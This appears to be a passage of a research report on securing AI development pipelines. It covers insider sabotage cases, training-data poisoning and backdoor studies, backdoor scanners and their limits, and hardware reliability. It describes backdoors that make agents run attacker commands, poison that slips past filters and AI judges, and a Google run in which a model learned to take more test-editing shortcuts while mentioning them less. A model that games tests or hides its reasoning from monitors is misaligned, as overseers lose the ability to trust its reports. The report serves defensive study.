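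According to the colleagues, engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle spent months looking for the cause, and Tian attended some of their meetings. On 30 July, someone happened to notice altered PyTorch code on one machine. The machine's login records showed that only Tian and its owner had used it, and the team found suspicious scripts in Tian's folder the next day.

These are allegations from one side, and Tian had not responded to the new details when the reports came out. The first court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's larger claim. The company's appeal is pending.

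Even by Tian's account, he could stop another person's training jobs. Separate accounts with narrow permissions should have prevented that. If his former colleagues are right, ByteDance also needed to check file hashes, because a script can restore an altered file's date but not its hash. Comparing the shared weights and PyTorch files with trusted hashes before each run could have revealed in minutes the tampering that allegedly took months to find. ByteDance would have had to store the trusted hashes where an intern with administrator rights could not edit them.

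Ordinary access controls and checks on each component's origin would both have helped, but a limit on outgoing data would not have, because nothing had to leave the cluster.

### An insider who deleted training data: a Beijing company

Another engineer in Beijing, surnamed Wang, deleted a different department's files with a single command. He worked on AI for short dramas at a technology company. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that the company told his department three times in July and August 2024 to move its files to a new server cluster, and said the department would lose access to the old one. Wang acknowledged the message. His old account still worked on 3 September, four weeks after the last notice.

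Wang logged in and tried to list the files of the AI games department. When the system responded slowly, he used the highest administrator rights to delete everything in the folder, then went home. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later. By then the command had erased 89 terabytes, including years of training material and models the company had built to create 3D images.

Wang claimed he thought nobody needed the data. Investigators concluded that he wanted to free up space to run a friend's models on the company's machines. In March 2026, a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan. A higher court rejected his appeal.

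The company could have stopped him by closing an account it had already said would lose access. Limiting his administrator rights to his own department's files would have protected the games department even if the account had stayed open. An alert on mass deletion could have saved most of the data, since the command removed only about 5 terabytes an hour on average. NIST's moderate baseline covers managing accounts, limiting permissions and keeping backups, so the first of the four views deals with this case almost completely.

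### The cases set against the controls

The table shows, for each of the four views, whether its main measures would probably have prevented the compromise or greatly reduced the harm. RAND's levels include a lot of ordinary security, so the "matched to attacker" column counts only what SL3 and above would add.

| Case | Missing or late control | Existing controls, adapted | Verified origin | Matched to attacker | Restrained agents |
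|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Separation of the scanner from publishing credentials; fixed versions | Yes | Partly | Little | Little |
| OpenAI and TanStack | Waiting period for new packages; separate storage for signing keys | Yes | Little | Little | Little |
| OpenCode | Separate, limited keys for each tool | Partly | Little | Little | Partly |
| Google | Prompt review of logged uploads; narrower access | Partly | Little | Partly | Little |
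| ByteDance | Separate permissions; hashes of shared files | Yes | Partly | Partly | Little |
| Beijing company | Closure of old accounts; limits on deletion | Yes | Little | Little | Little |

Saying that a control would have stopped a compromise assumes that the organisation would have applied it everywhere. OpenAI had chosen the right setting but had not yet installed it on two devices. Google was recording transfers, but nobody examined them closely enough. An assessor who only asked whether each company had the control might have passed both.

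The last column reflects the choice of cases, because people planned all of these attacks. It would look quite different for incidents in which an agent acted without instructions.

### Whether ordinary failures explain most compromises

Existing controls would have stopped four of the six compromises, which supports the claim that most compromises come from ordinary security failures. The attackers rarely needed unusual skill. Ding's theft lasted about a year at one of the world's largest technology companies, yet the judge in his case called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. TanStack is the main exception, since its attackers found a route that the maintainers had not anticipated.

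Fixing ordinary failures first makes sense whoever the attackers are. The North Korean group behind the Axios compromise reached OpenAI's signing workflow through a shared library, and TeamPCP later reached OpenAI employees' devices in much the same way. Even a well-funded attacker has no reason to use a difficult method while an easy one still works. Closing the easy routes won't keep out the most capable states, but it forces them to spend more and take greater risks.

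The reply is that thefts by states would be the hardest to detect, which is persuasive given how these cases came to light. A bug in the LiteLLM malware crashed a computer. Ding pitched his start-up in public. The Beijing deletion stopped a whole department's work, and ByteDance's engineers were already looking for the cause of their failed runs. By contrast, someone who quietly copies a checkpoint leaves the original in place and doesn't interrupt training.

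This could badly distort the record. Suppose careless attackers and careful ones each carry out 100 compromises, and 90 of the careless attackers' compromises become public but only five of the careful ones' do. Careless attackers would then account for about 95% of the known compromises but only half of the total. Nobody knows the true rates, so the six cases cannot settle the argument.

Public evidence of state theft has also become weaker in one respect. The US Department of Justice described Ding's conviction by a jury in January 2026 as the first for AI-related economic espionage. In August, the judge threw out all seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge also noted that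 nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

The theft convictions stood. In September, the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and called his conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that he must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The case is good evidence that insiders steal AI secrets, though we can learn little from it about how states steal them.

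The argument that thefts may go unseen is consistent with hundreds of them or with none. It justifies caution about the public record, but it doesn't show how much a laboratory should spend on controls.

Deliberate tests can provide some of the missing evidence. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 someone used Anthropic's Claude to break into ChatGPT as part of a bug-hunting programme. This exposed a weakness without an actual theft. A laboratory could go further by storing a decoy checkpoint among its real ones and hiring a team to copy it without being noticed. If the team succeeds and no alarm goes off, the fact that the laboratory has never detected a theft is weak evidence that none has happened.

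## Whether tampering with training data can be caught before release

ByteDance could have found altered weights by comparing them with a trusted hash. That doesn't work for text that an attacker poisoned before the developer first downloaded it, because the developer then records the hash of the poisoned version. The developer has to find the poison in the data or its effects in the finished model. Researchers have tested both approaches and found that each catches some simple kinds of poisoning, but no published method reliably catches carefully hidden poisoning.

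### What SP 800-218A asks developers to check

Practice PW.3 covers the data used to train, test, fine-tune and align a model. Its one high-priority task (PW.3.1) is to analyse the data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using it. Booth and colleagues suggest methods such as anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, and recommend that developers consider human review as well. They give no figures for how much poisoned data any of these methods detects.

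The next task (PW.3.2, medium priority) is to track where the data came from, when known, and to record which data has no known origin. Booth and colleagues concede that developers cannot always verify provenance because it "is not always known". Even if a web crawler records the address of every page, the developer cannot tell from the address who wrote the comments on that page.

PW.3.3, also medium priority, is to add adversarial samples (inputs designed to mislead a model) to the training and test data. This can prepare a model for attacks the developer has thought of, but it is unlikely to help against a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knows.

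### How cheaply outsiders could alter a dataset

Much of the early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data and studied the effects. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether that assumption was realistic. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If the registration of a website's domain name lapses, whoever buys the name controls what later users download from those addresses.

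The team calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets for $60. In the smaller one, LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets the team examined.

Wikipedia's regular snapshots had a different weakness, which was that they copied articles in a predictable order. Someone could change an article just before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the change even though editors usually undo vandalism on the site within minutes.

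Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of either kind on a web-scale dataset. They recommended publishing a hash for each item, and either randomising the order of snapshots or holding back recent edits until moderators had seen them. Six of the ten datasets adopted the hashes.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers had usually described how much training data an attacker controls as a percentage of the total. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a percentage was the right measure in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per weight, so the larger models received more text.

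The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions. Each document contained a piece of ordinary writing, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller model sizes and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor worked if a model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed.

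Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, so the team tried other behaviours. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that it would comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Outsiders can reach fine-tuning data less easily than the public web, so the Llama result matters most for developers who buy examples from contractors.

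### Why a fixed number of documents weakens percentage checks

The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. If an attack needs *n* documents of *L* tokens and the dataset has *T* tokens, the poisoned share is *nL*/*T*. Doubling the dataset halves this share but doesn't change the attacker's work.

| Size of dataset | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | Documents to read for a 95% chance of seeing one of the 250 |
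|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-weight model) | 0.0035% | 7,100 | 144,000 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-weight model) | 0.00016% | 155,000 | 3.1 million |
| 15 trillion tokens (extrapolation) | 0.0000028% | 8.9 million | 180 million |

The last column assumes that the documents in the dataset average 1,000 tokens and that a person picks them at random. The last row also assumes that 250 documents would still be enough at that scale, which nobody has shown.

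If a developer investigated any group of similar documents that exceeded 0.1% of the data, the 250 documents would fall below this threshold in every row, by a wider margin in each successive row. A threshold low enough to catch them would cause many false alarms, because a large crawl contains many harmless groups of 250 similar pages, such as copies of a software licence.

A developer can tolerate false alarms if it deletes whatever the filter flags. A filter that wrongly removed 1% of the 260-billion-token dataset would delete about 2.6 million harmless documents. The developer could do without them, though nobody could review them by hand. Poisoned documents that the filter misses are the bigger problem. In this experiment, 100 poisoned documents failed to create a backdoor, so a filter that removed 60% of 250 would probably have prevented one. If an attacker planted 10,000, the filter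 would have to remove 99% to leave only 100.

### Whether later training removes the poison

When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survived fine-tuning, so it remained possible that ordinary training would remove most attacks.

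Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that it does not always do so. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, planted a more harmful behaviour, in which an agent runs an attacker's program on the user's machine. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used clean data to train them into agents. This later training included example answers, human preferences and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

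The backdoor survived all three stages. When the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for the mid-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

The main experiments used about 500,000 short documents, so they don't show that 250 can plant a lasting, harmful behaviour in an agent. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests, compared with 20% in a matching run with the full set. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective trigger with fewer documents, so the number it needs is unknown.

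*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. The researchers tried to make models favour one company over a competitor without using a trigger. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining tokens raised the preference for the chosen company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. Smaller models kept more of the effect, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more.

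The two results are compatible. Fine-tuning covers many ordinary questions, so it has many chances to change a general preference, but it may never include the trigger and so never train the model out of the triggered response. The studies also used different training recipes and measures of success, so a direct comparison is unreliable.

Specialised training may remove backdoors better than ordinary fine-tuning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a technique that trains a model against disturbances to its internal activity, which improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. The technique worked in the models that researchers tested, but it may not work in others.

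All the pretraining backdoors above produce fixed or simple output (gibberish, German or one set command). Hu and colleagues note that they have not shown whether poisoned data can plant behaviour that adapts to context, such as adding a different subtle flaw to each program a coding model writes. Such a backdoor would be more dangerous, and might need far more poisoned data. The largest model pretrained from scratch in these studies had 13 billion weights, so conclusions about leading models are also extrapolations.

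### Fixed snapshots and limits on sources

A fixed snapshot with a hash for each item lets a developer detect practically any change made after it recorded the hashes, but not tampering that happened earlier. Harmless changes, such as resizing a picture or saving it in another format, also change the hash and cause false alarms. A developer can avoid most of these by keeping its own copy of the items instead of downloading them again. Engineers can also use that copy to trace a suspicious phrase, such as the clinic's name in the earlier example, to its source and remove that source before they retrain.

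Restricting data sources could keep some poisoned text out of the training data. Graf and colleagues examined 181,857 pages from a public web crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They propose removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing snapshots of a page to find newly added comments. No measured detection rates support these proposals yet. An attacker could also evade the snapshot comparison by posting before the earlier snapshot is taken.

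Strict limits on training sources would exclude a lot of text. Wikipedia, for example, makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open dataset, and anyone can edit it. Dropping comments would remove less text, but comments include useful answers to technical questions. A developer could reasonably keep comments from sites with active moderators and drop the rest.

### What filters catch

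Graf and colleagues also measured how much poison ordinary filtering removes. They replaced real comments in crawled pages with poisoned ones, without posting anything online, and ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the affected pages then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Since 3.4% of pages have comments, multiplying these three rates gives an overall inclusion rate of about 0.13%.

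The dataset's filters removed 94.5% of poisoned pages, but they also removed 92.8% of pages with genuine comments. They were rejecting low-quality web pages and barely distinguished poisoned comments from real ones. At the overall rate, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Another dataset's filters might be stricter or looser.

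Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training, which helps against some kinds of poison. In the same study, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. A good rewrite keeps a document's meaning, including any false claims. Hu and colleagues warned of a similar problem, that poison written in ordinary prose contains little that a filter can detect. Their most effective documents stated the link between trigger and command as if it were a routine technical fact.

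Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for closer checks, but Draganov, Dur and colleagues showed in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that these checks can fail too. They instructed a model to like a particular country, person or religion, and had it give short answers to everyday requests. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or detectably favoured it. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference.

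On a standard poisoned dataset, a word-frequency filter and an AI judge both caught 100% of the poisoned examples, with false-alarm rates of 0% and 6%. On a new poisoned dataset, neither caught more than 6%, even when the researchers told the judge how the attack worked and what its target was. This was no better than chance, since the basic versions of the two filters also flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset. The preference the attack planted in the model survived all eleven data-level defences the researchers tried, including paraphrasing every answer, although a classifier trained on real examples of the poison did stop the attack for one of the four targets.

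Draganov and colleagues found that this attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, a weakness the 250-document attack lacks. Poisoning 2,000 examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 in 10,000, and most of their datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers. The attacker would therefore probably have to be a major supplier of the data, and a developer could reduce the risk by capping the share that comes from any one supplier. The number of documents an attacker needs depends on what they want the model to learn, so 250 is not a universal threshold.

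### What backdoor scans detect

A scan looks for a backdoor in the finished model, so it can work even if the poisoned data is no longer available. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that first gets a model to repeat text it has memorised. Backdoored models tend to leak the examples that taught them the backdoor, often including the trigger. The scanner then tests fragments of this text for signs of a trigger, such as making the model ignore the rest of the prompt or give nearly the same answer every time.

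*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares methods of finding triggers, using about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. It assumes a defender who has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) instead looks for unusual patterns in how fine-tuning changed the weights.

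| Method | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, on backdoors with a fixed output | 36 of 41 models (88%) | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Trying possible triggers one by one (Hughes and colleagues) | Real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests | Many harmless strings on some models |
| Examining changes in the weights | All of 50 suspect models | 2 of 6 clean models, then 0 of 6 after a correction |

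The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. They are good, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 13. Microsoft advises against relying on the scanner alone and says it works best when the trigger always leads to the same response. It would therefore work better on an agent with one fixed malicious command than on a coding model that introduces varied flaws.

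The one-by-one search was easier than a real investigation because Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to the list of about 24,000 random tokens they tried. Their test shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger that is already on the list, but not that a defender can find one. On one model, 97% of the random tokens produced the unwanted behaviour, so the trigger's high score did not distinguish it from them. Searching for longer triggers would be harder, because 24,000 tokens form 576 million possible two-token phrases. Three more sophisticated search methods never found the planted trigger, and instead found general-purpose inputs that defeat a model's safeguards.

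The false alarms from examining weights came from two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The correction removed these false alarms, but for one family of models the alarm threshold is based on a single clean example. A method that examines what fine-tuning changed is unlikely to reveal a backdoor that was already in the pretrained model.

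A scan can be useful without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that, on a well-known type of backdoored model, gave its highest rankings to phrases related to the trigger. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but they would have given an investigator a topic to search for in the training data.

### What behavioural tests detect

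Ordinary capability tests are close to useless for detecting tampering with training data. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. When the trigger was absent, the finished agents issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples.

Tests of truthfulness may be more informative. Hughes and colleagues found that some backdoored models' scores on one such test differed by up to 10 percentage points from those of matching clean models, while their other scores barely differed. Whether the truthfulness score rose or fell depended on what the researchers had planted. But a developer that doesn't know its data has been poisoned has no matching clean model for comparison, and many harmless changes to training could also shift a score by a few points.

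Draganov and colleagues questioned their models directly about the models' preferences. An AI judge flagged every evaluation of the models with a constant preference as suspicious, but it also flagged 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned model. The method did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. An automated auditing tool called Petri could hardly distinguish either kind of poisoned model from the unpoisoned one.

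A test can catch a triggered behaviour only if it includes the trigger. It is very unlikely to include a rare string, but much more likely to include ordinary text from the environments where people will use the model. A developer could therefore test its agents in realistic copies of those environments and record every command. It could also repeat each task many times, since a single attempt may miss a behaviour that appears once in 32 attempts.

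Hu and colleagues think checking an agent's commands before they run is more practical than guaranteeing clean data. A laboratory can run these checks on its own agents from the first day of testing. If the machine blocks attempts to download and run unapproved programs, the attacker's command fails even if nobody finds the trigger or the documents that planted it.

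## Whether accidental failures call for the same controls as attacks

Blocking an AI agent's unapproved download works whether an attacker poisoned the agent's training data or the agent made a mistake. Much of the damage in a development pipeline happens without an attacker, as when a cable fails, a chip miscalculates, or an engineer feeds the wrong text to a scoring program. A pipeline is reliable if its training runs finish and produce the model the developer intended, and if staff can find and undo a bad change.

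Hardware faults are much easier to study than attacks because nobody aims them at the least protected checkpoint or times them to come after testing. Engineers can therefore count failures and calculate what a safeguard is worth. Companies also have less reason to hide a broken memory chip than a theft.

### How often training runs stop

In most large training runs, all the processors work in step, so one failure stops them all and the job restarts from its last checkpoint. The best-known record is from the training of Meta's Llama 3, a model with 405 billion weights. *MoFa* (2025) reports 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 processors, or one every 186 minutes. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), but automated recovery kept the cluster training more than 90% of the time.

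*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 processors, with 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If both clusters had eight processors to a server, the rate per server was about 40% lower than in the earlier run. Faulty computation in the processors, previously the most common cause, had dropped to fourth, partly because Meta removed faulty units quickly. The most common cause was now faults in the processors' memory.

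Meta puts the failure rate for a cluster of 100,000 processors at one every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job takes up to ten minutes, which can leave only eight for training. Meta therefore divides the cluster into 10 to 20 groups that each hold a full copy of the model. When a processor fails, only its group restarts and the others continue, which cuts the stall to three minutes.

| Job | Processors | Time between failures | Share of time spent training |
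|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 186 minutes | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, three months | 9,600 | Not given | 97% |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | About 2.6 hours (calculated) | 95–97% |
| Meta, whole job restarts | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |
| Meta, one group restarts | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 80% |

The last two rows are less certain than the others. Salpekar and colleagues call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, and they measured the shorter stall in a single experiment. If failures rose only in proportion to the number of servers, the rate from the 32,000-processor job would imply a failure about every 50 minutes.

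A figure of that order is still plausible. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate, for network links alone, that a cluster with 100,000 links lasting five years each on average will have its first failure within half an hour (five years divided by 100,000 is 26 minutes). Other developers have had fewer failures. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), on a family of language models, reports an average of four days between failures of core hardware and a longest gap of 21 days. A developer should therefore plan from its own failure records rather than Meta's.

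Some components slow down instead of stopping, which is harder to notice. *MCCL* cites an average of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion. To find the machine holding up the rest, Meta built a tool that collects tracing data from every processor and identifies which ones the others are waiting for. Salpekar and colleagues tested it by causing about 1,500 failures that made jobs hang. It identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and gave a short list containing it in the rest. Few of the security controls proposed for developers come with a comparable figure for how well they work.

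### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. Suppose training pauses for *S* minutes to save a checkpoint, a failure happens every *M* minutes on average, and the job saves every *T* minutes. Saving takes up a share *S*/*T* of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves, so it costs *T*/2 minutes of work, or a share *T*/(2*M*). The total, *S*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*), is smallest when

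*T* = √(2*SM*).

With the Llama 3 failure rate and a one-minute save, *T* is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes.

| Interval | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20% | 1% | 21% |
| 19 minutes | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 60 minutes | 2% | 16% | 18% |

Faster saving cuts the loss to about 3% if the system copies its state to ordinary memory in five seconds and writes it to disk while training continues. The best interval between saves then falls to under six minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes and a one-minute save, the best interval is six minutes and a third of the time is lost, even before counting restarts. Meta's new design, built to shorten the stalls after failures, writes a checkpoint to permanent storage only every 100 training steps, or about 33 minutes. A group that restarts can copy the current state from a healthy group, and needs the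 stored checkpoint only if the whole system goes down.

The formula leaves out restart time and assumes that staff notice a failure at once. If a fault has been damaging the model unnoticed for two days, the developer needs a checkpoint from before the fault began.

Keeping every checkpoint is a poor solution, because each extra copy also needs guarding against theft. A 54-day run that saves every 19 minutes produces about 4,000 checkpoints. For a model with a trillion weights, the weights alone would take up 8 petabytes. A developer could keep every checkpoint from the past day and one from each earlier day, which would leave about 130. Moving the older ones offline would also protect them from a mistaken command.

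### Wrong results without an error

The main reason to keep those older copies is silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns a wrong answer and the job carries on. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) traces most cases to hidden defects that cause errors only under certain conditions or after enough wear. The wrong values are rare but can be far from the right ones. Large training runs are especially likely to expose such defects because, as *LLM-PRISM* (2026) points out, they work the hardware hard enough to trigger faults that factory tests would miss.

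One faulty chip can affect the whole model. In a typical training run, each group of processors calculates an adjustment to the weights, and the system combines these adjustments into a single update. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) cites ByteDance's observation that one corrupted adjustment can corrupt the update for every processor. *TrainSDC* (2026) finds that some errors fade as training continues, while others push later updates in the wrong direction and leave lasting damage. It also finds that the largest initial error does not necessarily do the most damage.

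Measurements of how often silent corruption happens are rough. Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it, according to *LLM-PRISM*, and in 2023 Google estimated that an event would affect the training of its Gemini models every week or two. In Meta's later job, 37 interruptions, or 5.5%, fell into a category that combines silent corruption with other numerical errors. These counts include only corruption that somebody noticed, so the true figures are probably higher.

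Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, and some of the investigations took several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped above 10 million. The engineers used the position of those weights to identify the server that had calculated them.

A hash would not have caught this, because the server computes the wrong weights, then saves and hashes them correctly, so every later check passes. The developer has to repeat the calculation instead. Meta runs the same short training job on many servers and looks for any whose checkpoints differ. To make the results comparable, it fixes the order of the data and switches off several optimisations, which avoids the rounding differences that Liu and Tsai encountered.

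The same test could expose a server whose software someone had altered, as allegedly happened at ByteDance. Passing it is weaker evidence against sabotage than against an accidental fault, because malicious code could detect the test and behave normally. A defective chip can also pass if the fault does not appear during the test, but repeating the test gives another chance to catch it.

Some defences are designed to limit the damage while training continues. *TrainSDC* describes one that kept results close to fault-free training when faults were sparse. With it, training still converged when faults were frequent enough to make an unprotected run fail. Results against random hardware faults give little reason for confidence against an attacker who can choose which values to change.

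### Faults that developers introduce

Chip problems cause most interruptions to training runs, but a mistake in the training set-up can do more lasting harm because the run finishes normally. One such mistake is letting the reward depend on a model's written reasoning. OpenAI plans to avoid this by hiding the reasoning from its graders. Google has measured how this mistake affects a model's use of shortcuts, which earn the reward without doing the task as intended, such as editing a test so that it passes.

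Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses an existing run in which training had put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. The pressure taught the model to mention shortcuts less often without making it take fewer. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

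This was one small run that contributed to no released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other runs. But in a comparable Google run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which makes the pressure on the reasoning the likely cause. The run illustrates why Google avoids training directly against the programs that monitor a model's reasoning, a policy that the blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

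Anthropic accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to the reward signal when training models that it released. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's own reports that a technical error caused this in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in a much smaller number of episodes, mostly near the end of training.

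Nobody knows how much these incidents changed the models. Redwood Research thinks the incidents make the models' written reasoning less trustworthy, but guesses that they are not the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's.

Redwood Research estimates that its suggested remedy would take a few hours' work. It says that a person who read 100 random examples of what the reward program received, and who knew that the reasoning should not be there, would probably have found the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 will miss them all only about once in 4,000 tries. The earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same sample would have had at most a 1% chance of including a faulty one. An automated test that changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the reward changes is better for errors this rare.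 Redwood Research calls its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic speculation, so its estimate of the work required may be too low.

A company that withdrew Mythos Preview and rolled back to Opus 4.6 would have returned to a model with the same fault. Booth and colleagues recommend criteria for returning to a previous version of a model "and its components" (RV.2.2). The components matter because if engineers restore old weights but leave the faulty reward program in place, the next training run will repeat the mistake.

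To find a sound version of a model, engineers need a record of the code, data and settings that went into each version. Booth and colleagues recommend documenting the entire training process (PS.3.1). They rate that task low priority and RV.2.2 high, but a developer can hardly carry out RV.2.2 without that documentation and should give both tasks the same priority.

### Controls that serve both purposes

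Some of NIST's controls already cover both accidents and attacks. Booth and colleagues want developers to prevent unauthorised changes to code and data, "both inadvertent and intentional" (PS.1). NIST's outline for predictive AI includes SC-05(03), a control against attacks that overload a system, and uses it partly to stop a model's own uncontrolled updates from overloading the system.

Impact analysis (CM-04) is probably the most useful of the shared controls for training faults. Before a change goes ahead, staff work out what it could affect. NIST warns in the outline that a minor configuration change could significantly alter a model's behaviour, and extends the analysis beyond infrastructure to software libraries, the data pipeline and the model's behaviour. For a new reward program, the reviewer could ask for a list of everything the program reads. That list might have exposed Anthropic's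 errors, whereas a reviewer who only checked that the code ran would have approved the program.

| Control | Accident it can limit | Attack it can limit |
|---|---|---|
| Change control (CM-03) | An engineer edits the wrong setting | An insider needs a second person's approval |
| Impact analysis (CM-04) | A reward program reads text it should not | A reviewer notices an unexplained new permission |
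| Version records (CM-02, PS.3.1) | Staff find when a fault began | Investigators find who changed a file |
| Integrity checks (SI-07) | A disk damages a stored checkpoint | Somebody replaces a checkpoint |
| Staged release | A faulty model reaches 1% of users first | A tampered model does too, if its behaviour shows |
| Rollback (RV.2.2) | The developer restores a sound version | The same, if the attacker did not reach that version |

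The same control may need to be set up differently for accidents and attacks. A simple checksum will reveal a damaged file, but an attacker can alter a file and make the checksum match, so security needs a cryptographic hash stored where the attacker can't edit it. Two backups on separate disks protect against a failed disk, but not against someone who has the password to both.

Staged release has a similar limit. If a fault affects one answer in 1,000, a trial with 10,000 requests will probably reveal it. A backdoor with a secret trigger could go undetected in the same trial.

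### Where reliability and security conflict

Security and reliability conflict most sharply during outages. *SIGMA* (2025) calculates that a six-hour recovery on 2,048 processors wastes over 12,000 processor-hours. Under RAND's SL4, at least 24 hours should pass between proposing and approving a change to code that accesses the weights. If restarting a cluster of 100,000 processors required such a change, the wait alone would waste 2.4 million processor-hours, so engineers would look for a way round the rule.

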